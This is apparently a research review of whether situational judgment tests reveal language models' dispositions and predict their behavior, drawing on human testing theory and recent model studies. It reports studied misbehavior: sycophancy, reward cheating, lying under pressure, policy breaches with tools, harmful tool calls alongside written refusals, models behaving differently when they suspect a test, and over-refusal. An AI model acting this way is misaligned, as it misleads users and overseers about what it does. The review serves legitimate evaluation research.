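Some of ChatGPT's mistakes seem to result from such a preference. In one item that Borchert and her colleagues discuss, a doctor arrives home and remembers an urgent blood test that nobody has done. ChatGPT ranked going straight back to the hospital as the best response, but the official key ranks it among the worse ones and puts phoning the ward higher. Like Anna, who approved of quietly doing a late colleague's work, ChatGPT rated self-sacrifice too highly. In another item, a medical student has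 probably obtained details of an upcoming exam, and ChatGPT ranked involving the student's supervisor lower than the key does. Borchert and her colleagues chose these items because ChatGPT did especially badly on them, so they don't show how common such errors are.

The Geneva test about other people's emotions gives the best evidence that models can do more than pick the kindest option. Each item offers five ways of handling a conflict: accommodating the other person, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding the conflict. The correct choice depends on the circumstances, and each is correct in four of the 20 items. A model that always collaborated would score 20 percent, but the six models averaged 75 percent. They must have used details of the situations, and their choices mostly matched the theory of conflict management behind the answer key. This is close to what Lievens and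 Motowidlo mean by general domain knowledge.

### Repeating the human experiments on models

In studies of people, changing "should" to "would" in the instructions, removing the situation descriptions, and scoring answers for traits helped separate knowledge from disposition. Neither Mittelstädt and colleagues nor Schlegel and colleagues removed any descriptions or varied the instruction within a test when they tested language models.

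In Schlegel and her co-authors' tests, the models scored 78 percent when asked which action would be most effective and 75 percent when asked what they themselves would do. The two tests used different items, so this comparison can't show the effect of the instruction. But the high score on the second test suggests that models answer "what would you do?" much as they would answer "what is the right thing to do?". The medical college candidates in the 2009 experiment seem to have done the same.

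Huang and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They asked four models to select the action that best reflected a given value, and then to answer the same item as a person who holds that value. The models picked the intended action 89 percent of the time under the first instruction and less often under the second. The largest average drop was 3.9 percentage points, for Gemini. Huang and colleagues call this drop a resistance to role-play and a gap between knowing and doing.

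That interpretation goes too far. A person who values achievement may still leave work early to look after a sick child, so a good imitation of that person should sometimes choose actions that don't serve achievement. Both instructions also test whether the model can match actions to a value the researcher has named, not what the model itself favors, so the comparison differs from the one between "should" and "would" in people.

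Testing models without the situation descriptions would show how well they can judge the options alone. On a 35-item teamwork test, people who saw only the options still beat guessing by about three quarters of the usual margin, and models that have learned general rules about teamwork might do at least as well. On the Geneva test about other people's emotions, however, models' scores should fall sharply, because the right way to handle a conflict depends on the circumstances. If their scores did not fall, the wording of the options would probably be revealing the answers.

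Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used something close to two scoring keys. They turned statements from questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into about 2,300 scenarios in which a user asks for advice. Each scenario has two actions, one that expresses the trait and one that opposes it, and ten people chose the better action. The researchers then asked 25 models for free-form advice and used another model to classify which action the advice supported.

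The trait key shows how often a model recommends, say, the assertive action, and the human choices show whether people think that action is right in each situation. Where at least eight of the ten people agreed, the large models usually recommended the same action, but even some of the best recommended the opposite one in 15 to 20 percent of cases. Small models often did little better than chance. The large models had therefore learned much more about when to express a trait.

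But the most popular action may not be the most effective. In one scenario, a colleague is spreading damaging lies in an office that hates conflict. Eight of ten people said to confront the colleague immediately, while Gemini 3 Flash's answer was to let it go. An experienced manager might agree with the model, or reject both actions. Ten raters is also a small sample. Even if the public were evenly split, at least eight of the ten would agree about 11 percent of the time by chance, so some of the models' apparent errors are on questions that have no agreed answer. If experts also rated how effective each action is, the same scenarios could show whether models' answers favor a trait even when acting on it is ineffective.

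### Whether scenarios reveal a model's personality

Some machine-learning researchers use scenarios for the opposite purpose, to measure a model's personality. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *UPLex* that models trained to give approved answers respond poorly to direct questions, such as whether they are unconventional risk-takers. They write that a scenario can "bypass the preference defenses" of a model and so give a more trustworthy result. In one of their items, a partner suggests starting a YouTube channel about the test taker's hobbies, and the test taker must say whether they would be willing to share this passion with a wider audience.

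The practical part of the claim is plausible. A model that answers a direct question by explaining that it has no personality may still say what it would do about the YouTube channel. Models' questionnaire answers also seem to predict their other answers poorly. All 25 models in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios that divided people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also finds a gap between models' self-reports and their rated behavior.

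The answers to scenarios aren't necessarily truer. Although a scenario hides which trait the researcher wants to measure, a test taker can still see which answer sounds good. People find SJTs hard to fake when they don't know which response is best, but models that outscore people on expert-keyed tests know the best response more often. In the earlier model of faking, a test taker whose $f$ is close to 1 reveals only $K$, the knowledge of which response is best. If training to give approved answers pushes a language model's $f$ toward 1, a scenario will measure its knowledge better than its dispositions.

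Li and his co-authors cite Lievens and Motowidlo in support of SJTs, but Lievens and Motowidlo argue that SJTs measure general domain knowledge. Li and his co-authors also write that SJTs have higher validity than cognitive ability tests, whereas the 2022 estimates for job performance put SJTs slightly lower. Evidence that SJTs predict people's performance would not show that they reveal personality in either people or models.

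The experiments in the UPLex paper mainly test a way of changing how a model writes. The method has a setting that raises or lowers the probability of words that were common in answers written to express a trait. Another language model then rates how strongly the new answers express that trait. In all six models, the ratings rose steadily as the setting increased, which is good evidence that the method can control how the models write. But answers with more of a trait's typical vocabulary should get higher ratings for that trait whether or not the original answers reflected a lasting disposition.

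Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, offer better support for scenarios. They wrote situations for police officers with six reasonable responses, one for each trait in the HEXACO model, and had models answer in the role of many different invented officers. The trait scores were stable across repeated runs and predicted results on other tests, including one of emotional intelligence, better than questionnaire scores did. Yost and colleagues interpret the trait scores as stable tendencies, not as human personality. However, each prompt told the model what kind of officer to imitate, so consistent answers may reflect knowledge of how such an officer would act. The link to emotional intelligence scores doesn't rule this out, because those scores also depend on knowledge.

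Scenarios may still be able to measure a model's dispositions, since people's scores on the trait-scored SJT by Mussel and his co-authors closely tracked their self-described traits. The most promising items for models are those on which people disagree, because knowing the approved answer then helps little. In scenarios that split people about evenly, each model in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study still recommended the same action in more than 90 percent of its answers on average. A clear human consensus cannot explain this consistency. It could come from a disposition, or from a small difference in wording that tips the model toward the same action every time. Rewording the scenarios without changing the choice would help to distinguish these explanations.

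## Whether the answers of language models predict their behavior

A developer who gives an SJT to a language model may hope that the scores predict how it will behave, since a few hundred answers are much easier to collect than observations of the model dealing with real customers or colleagues. SJTs predict people's job performance with an average validity of .26, but this is evidence about models only if the reasons SJTs work for people also apply to models.

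### What the human evidence depends on

A validity coefficient is a correlation across individuals, so it requires many individuals who differ, but language models give fairly similar answers. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one recommendation from each of ten models from different families, at least 83 percent agreed on average, even in scenarios that split people evenly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that preferences were also similar among 20 models that had to carry out whichever tasks they chose.

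Models differ more in how they work. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks for a simulated user, three times each. Another model then labeled every run on 23 habits, such as when the model asks the user questions. When a model's profile from a tenth of the tasks was compared with all the models' profiles from the remaining tasks, the closest match was the same model 80 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. Models therefore have stable differences in conduct that a test could try to predict.

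There are few models to compare, so the correlation between their answers and their behavior is hard to estimate precisely. With 25 models, a correlation of .20 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.21 to .55. Models from one family are also too alike to count as separate individuals. Some researchers therefore create more "individuals" by changing a model's settings or asking it to play different characters, but the resulting correlation describes the settings or characters rather than the models.

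The human argument also needs people's knowledge to take some color from their own dispositions. An answer reveals something about the person who gives it partly because it is slightly wrong. According to the idea of dispositional fit, agreeable people overrate considerate actions. In symbols,

$$R_{ij} = E_j + \lambda\,\theta_i\,T_j + e_{ij}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of action $j$, $E_j$ is how effective the action really is, $T_j$ is how strongly it expresses the trait, and $\theta_i$ is the person's own level of the trait, with 0 as the average. The constant $\lambda$ is how much the trait colors the judgment. If $\lambda$ is .5, someone one standard deviation above average in agreeableness overrates an action with a $T$ of 2 by a full point, and someone one standard deviation below average underrates it by a point. A researcher who knows $E$ and $T$ can work back from these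 errors to $\theta$.

Averaging the ratings of many people removes the middle term, because their values of $\theta$ average zero. If a model has learned something like the average opinion of many writers, its ratings may therefore reflect when each trait is effective, without any bias toward a trait of its own. The ratings would then be the same however the model tended to behave, so even a perfect score would not help predict its behavior. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result.

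Models sometimes err in the direction of a trait. In one of Taubenfeld and colleagues' scenarios, a manager who is terrified of layoffs asks whether to admit this to a panicking team. Nine of ten people said to hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. Taubenfeld and colleagues suggest that models share a bias toward encouraging people to express emotion. If so, we could learn something from it about models in general, but it would not help to distinguish one model from another.

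Finally, researchers need a record of behavior that is independent of the test. Supervisors' ratings provide one for employees, but the record for models usually comes from another test, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *The Personality Trap* (2026) warns that models may treat a questionnaire as an evaluation and present themselves well. If they do the same in the behavioral task, the two results can agree without predicting how the models behave in ordinary use.

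A good reply to these doubts is that a model's answer is itself behavior. When a user asks a chatbot what to do about a late colleague, the recommendation is the conduct that matters, and a scenario samples it directly. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) makes the related argument that psychologists define personality as inferred from behavior, so a model's choices in many structured situations are better evidence than its descriptions of itself. The training that shapes answers may also shape conduct. If rewarding considerate text also makes a model more considerate when it sends emails or edits files, its answers will predict its actions even if $\lambda$ is zero. The evidence so far on whether training has this effect is mostly discouraging.

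### Trait scores that predict other tests

The most developed attempt to validate SJTs for models is the police study by Yost and colleagues, in which each response option expresses one HEXACO trait. Psychologists wrote 20 base scenarios, and a language model produced variations that differed in urgency, threat, ambiguity and other features. Each invented officer had a name, age, education and family background, a scene in the style of a police memoir, and one of eight archetypes, such as the cooperative "Reciprocator" or the disengaged "Avoider". The study collected about four million answers, and the main results come from a small Gemma model with four billion parameters.

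To get trait scores from the choices, Yost and colleagues used an item response model, which estimates how the probability of each answer depends on unobserved traits. In the version for unordered options, the probability of choosing option $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\,a_k \cdot \theta + c_k}}{\sum_m e^{\,a_m \cdot \theta + c_m}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the officer's set of trait scores, $a_k$ is how strongly each trait draws officers to the option, and $c_k$ is how attractive the option is to all of them. If every officer picked the approved answer, the $c_k$ values alone would explain their choices.

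The reliabilities of the scores across repeated runs were above .86. The scores predicted performance on EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people, and models trained on their writing, may answer by repeating common falsehoods. Agreeableness correlated .70 with EmoBench when measured by the SJT and .51 when measured by a questionnaire. Agreeableness, openness, emotionality and honesty-humility were associated with higher EmoBench scores and lower TruthfulQA scores, while conscientiousness and extraversion showed the opposite pattern.

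That opposite pattern is evidence that the trait scores didn't only measure how capable the model was in each role. If they had, they should have correlated in the same direction with both benchmarks. But the pattern doesn't show that the scores reflect a disposition of the model, because the persona is a common cause of all the results. An instruction to play an officer who avoids work and people should make the model's answers less agreeable and also reduce its effort to understand someone's feelings. The "Avoider" did extremely badly on EmoBench.

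The stability also does not show that the model would have the same tendency in a new kind of situation. On the two benchmarks, the distribution of answers was identical in every run, so the model was evidently responding to the same prompt in the same way each time. The average effect of a persona also explained only 3.8 percent of the variance in choices, compared with 38.9 percent for the scenario.

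The main difficulty is that both benchmarks are themselves question-answering tests, so predicting scores on them is like validating a hiring test against another written test. To separate disposition from knowledge, Yost and colleagues would have needed to predict behavior in which a model can know the right answer and still fail to act on it, such as how an "officer" treats a caller over a long conversation.

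### When the "behavior" is another scenario

Several studies that compare models' values with their actions are limited because they measure actions by models' responses to scenarios. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial gaps in six models between the values they endorsed and the actions they selected. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios and found that models' stated values did not match the dialogue they wrote, even when they reasoned explicitly first. These results are evidence against relying on general statements of values. They provide little evidence about SJTs, because choosing an action or writing dialogue for a scenario is the kind of answer that still needs to be validated against behavior.

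The size of such gaps also depends on what answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) determined how each of 24 models ranked 16 values, once from abstract comparisons ("truthfulness or privacy?") and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, its two rankings correlated at about .2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about .7, because only its firmer preferences still counted. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered many models' correlations to zero or below, since few definite choices were left.

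Situational judgment tests usually make the test taker pick an option, and the pick may hide that a model has no settled preference. Mahajan and his co-authors found that some models took a neutral option in nearly every dilemma that offered one.

### Questionnaires compared with behavior in tasks

A stricter method is to give the model a task and record what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about the Big Five and self-regulation, then tasks that psychologists use with people. In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion and could change its answer. Other tasks measured stereotyping, whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy,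 and whether its confidence stayed the same when it reviewed its answer.

About 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. But only 52 percent of these went in the direction found in people, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, so a researcher who used human findings to predict a model's behavior from its answers would have done no better than guessing. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82 percent of its links in the human direction.

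Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. This made their questionnaire answers much more agreeable, but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. A persona can therefore change what a model writes about itself without much changing what it does, which is another reason for caution about the police study.

This was a hard test, though, because broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed about .20. The models also answered the questionnaires and did the tasks in separate conversations, and most of the variation within a model came from small changes in settings, which may produce little real difference to detect.

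Some of the same researchers addressed these objections in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They replaced questions about broad traits with questions about the exact behavior, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about .47. Eleven models answered the questions and did the tasks, either in one conversation or in two separate ones.

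| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation between answers to specific questions and behavior was .40 without the bias task, about as high as in people, while answers to Big Five questions still predicted almost nothing. Specific questions therefore work better than broad ones, which is encouraging for SJTs. But much of the agreement seems to arise because the model's earlier answers are still in its context. Without those answers in context, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a reliably positive correlation. Qwen 235B's correlation fell the most, from .72 to −.14.

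Sycophantic behavior was too unstable for any test to predict. Models gave fairly similar self-descriptions in the two settings (.59), but their sycophantic behavior in one setting was unrelated to their behavior in the other (−.02). Behavior on the bias task was almost perfectly stable (.98), but models that reported stronger intentions to avoid bias made *more* stereotyped associations, so predictions that took their answers at face value would be worse than predictions that ignored them.

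*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested whether human questionnaires cover the wrong things for models. It used 300 new items about tendencies such as adding disclaimers or refusing too readily, and compared the resulting scores with 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests. A sample of these answers was rated by 151 people. Self-described and rated behavior correlated only .09 on average. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at .40, but with 25 models even that could be chance. The human raters' scores correlated .51 with those of judge models, so there were visible differences in behavior to predict.

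The same study included scenario items with four options each. Scenario and direct items written for the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. Turning a questionnaire into scenarios evidently changes what the answers reflect, but the resulting ranking may not be more accurate.

### Knowing one's own behavior and knowing about AI assistants

A model may predict its own behavior correctly from general knowledge, without knowing anything about itself. For example, if it knows that most assistants refuse to help with fraud, it can predict that it will refuse too. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed a study with this problem in mind. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, cheating to get a reward, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies while using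 tools. They then asked each model to predict how often it would show a given behavior in each situation.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | .24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the items | .28 |
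| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | .35 |
| Other models' actual behavior | .53 |

The second row is the closest to an SJT with a behavioral tendency instruction, because the model sees a concrete situation and predicts what it would do. Its predictions are somewhat accurate, but asking it what AI agents in general would do predicts its behavior just as well. The answers therefore seem to reflect knowledge of how assistants usually behave. The .35 for other models' answers is partly due to averaging, which cancels out individual errors, but the answers about AI agents in general came from the same single model and did not benefit from averaging.

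This need not mean that models lack self-knowledge, since on some evaluations they all behave alike and there is little to know about a particular model. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that the share of reliable variation specific to each model was about 4 percent for a test of capability but about 97 percent for following policies while using tools. On the two policy evaluations, models' answers about themselves correlated more highly with their behavior (.11 and .22) than their answers about AI in general did (−.09 and .02). But other models' answers about themselves did equally well (.24 and .21), so the advantage does not look like self-knowledge. The models also saw only the start of these tasks, which makes a long interaction hard to predict.

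The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models gave estimates for harmful behaviors 15 percentage points lower than they gave for AI agents in general. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any school or college subject when a user objected, but it sometimes did.

Song and colleagues' results are a little better. They asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about their habits, including how they respond when a user's requirements conflict. The models' answers matched their most common behavior on 50.9 percent of the habits, compared with 33.3 percent for random choice. That is about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached 69.6 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 34.8. But random choice is a lenient comparison. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that asking the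 models about AI agents in general might have predicted their behavior equally well.

### Refusing in words and acting with tools

Models increasingly work as agents that can search, run code or send messages as well as write text. Like the medical student who knows how to calm a patient but does not do it, an agent can fail to use information it has. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied models moving through simple grid worlds. They used a model's reports and internal activity to estimate what it had inferred about its surroundings, and found that this information was often more reliable than the model's moves. They caution that such measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of a failure.

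Harmful requests allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can present the same request in conversation and with tools available. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused less often when they had tools, and even less often when the task was to use them. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6 percent of models' harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. In those cases, a researcher who read only the text would have concluded that the model had declined.

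These two results are strong evidence against assuming that training carries over from words to actions. They concern harmful requests, where developers have trained refusals intensively, and the gap between words and actions may be smaller for quarrels with colleagues. *Before Retrieval Begins* also reports that further training on written refusals reduced harmful tool calls in some models. Training on answers can therefore change behavior, as the reply to the skeptics assumes, but not reliably.

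### Models with a known tendency

The best evidence that answers can reveal dispositions comes from models that researchers have trained to have particular tendencies. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky choices that were never described as risky. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, a description they could not have copied from the training examples.

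Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made this idea more exact in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as two condos. They gave each character random weights from −100 to 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without including the weights in the training examples.

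After training, the models' choices closely followed the intended weights (*r* = .84 and .87). Plunkett and colleagues asked the models in a separate conversation how heavily each attribute counted. The answers correlated .54 and .50 with the weights the models were actually using, compared with .10 and −.01 for versions without the training. General knowledge cannot explain the difference, because the intended weights were random and so were as likely to favor low ceilings as high ones. After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to .74 and .75, even for characters that those examples did not cover.

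Other studies also found that some models' self-reports match their behavior. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found accurate reports of randomly generated preferences in a model with 32 billion parameters, but models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave misleading reports even though they made the right choices. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models trained into harmful behavior described themselves as more harmful, and that this reversed after corrective training. In one indirect question, the researchers told the model that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German, then recorded the language of its reply.

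These experiments refute the strong claim that a model's answers can reveal only general knowledge. They are harder to apply to ordinary models because the trained tendencies were strong and recent, and a preference for high ceilings is socially neutral. Developers have worked hard to teach models to disown sycophancy and dishonesty, which may be why models describe those tendencies so poorly. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also found that such self-description was specific to a domain, so a model that correctly reports a preference for risky bets may still be wrong about how it treats colleagues.

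None of these studies used an SJT. They asked models about their preferences or character, whereas an SJT infers a tendency from choices among actions. An SJT could in principle predict behavior better, because the model doesn't need an accurate view of itself as long as it chooses in the test as it would in the task.

### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would train tendencies into models, as these experiments did, and then give the models the situations of an SJT. Researchers could take several base models and train copies of each to be more or less accommodating toward colleagues, using examples of actions that never name the trait. They would randomly assign the strength of the tendency to each copy and check on new tasks that the training had worked.

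Every copy would then face the same situations in three forms: a question about which response is most effective, a question about what it would do, and a task in which it deals with the situation using a mailbox, a calendar and a half-finished report. Each form would need its own conversation, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to follow earlier answers that are still in their context. The tasks should look like ordinary work, not a test.

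Helping would work in half of the situations, as in the version of the late-report item with the sick parent, and backfire in the other half, as in the version with the three missed deadlines. If helping always worked, knowing what works and liking to help would lead to the same answers, as they do in many of the human tests.

The analysis could estimate the probability $P$ of the helpful response as

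$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta E + \gamma\,\theta$$

where $E$ is 1 if helping is effective and −1 if it is not, and $\theta$ is the trained tendency. Knowledge of what works shows up in $\beta$ and disposition in $\gamma$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 in the tasks. When helping is a mistake, a copy trained to accommodate ($\theta = 1$) would still help 50 percent of the time, and a copy trained not to ($\theta = -1$) only 12 percent. If their test answers reflected only knowledge, both would choose the helpful option 27 percent of the time, and the test would miss the difference completely.

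Estimating $\gamma$ separately for each form would distinguish three possibilities.

| What the answers reflect | $\gamma$, most effective response | $\gamma$, what the model would do | $\gamma$, task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only knowledge | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| Disposition, when the question is about the model | 0 | Positive | Positive |
| Knowledge colored by disposition | Positive | Positive | Positive |

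The last row would be a language model's equivalent of an implicit trait policy. Training the model to *act* accommodatingly would have led it to judge such actions as more effective, so $\lambda$ would not be zero after all.

The researchers should also ask each copy what AI agents in general would do, as Blandfort and Pawar did, to see whether its answers were specific to itself. They should then give the test to ordinary models and compare the scores with habits like those that Song and colleagues recorded. A tendency that someone has just trained into a model may show up in its answers more readily than one that developed unnoticed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .40, the researchers would need about 47 ordinary models, preferably from many different families.
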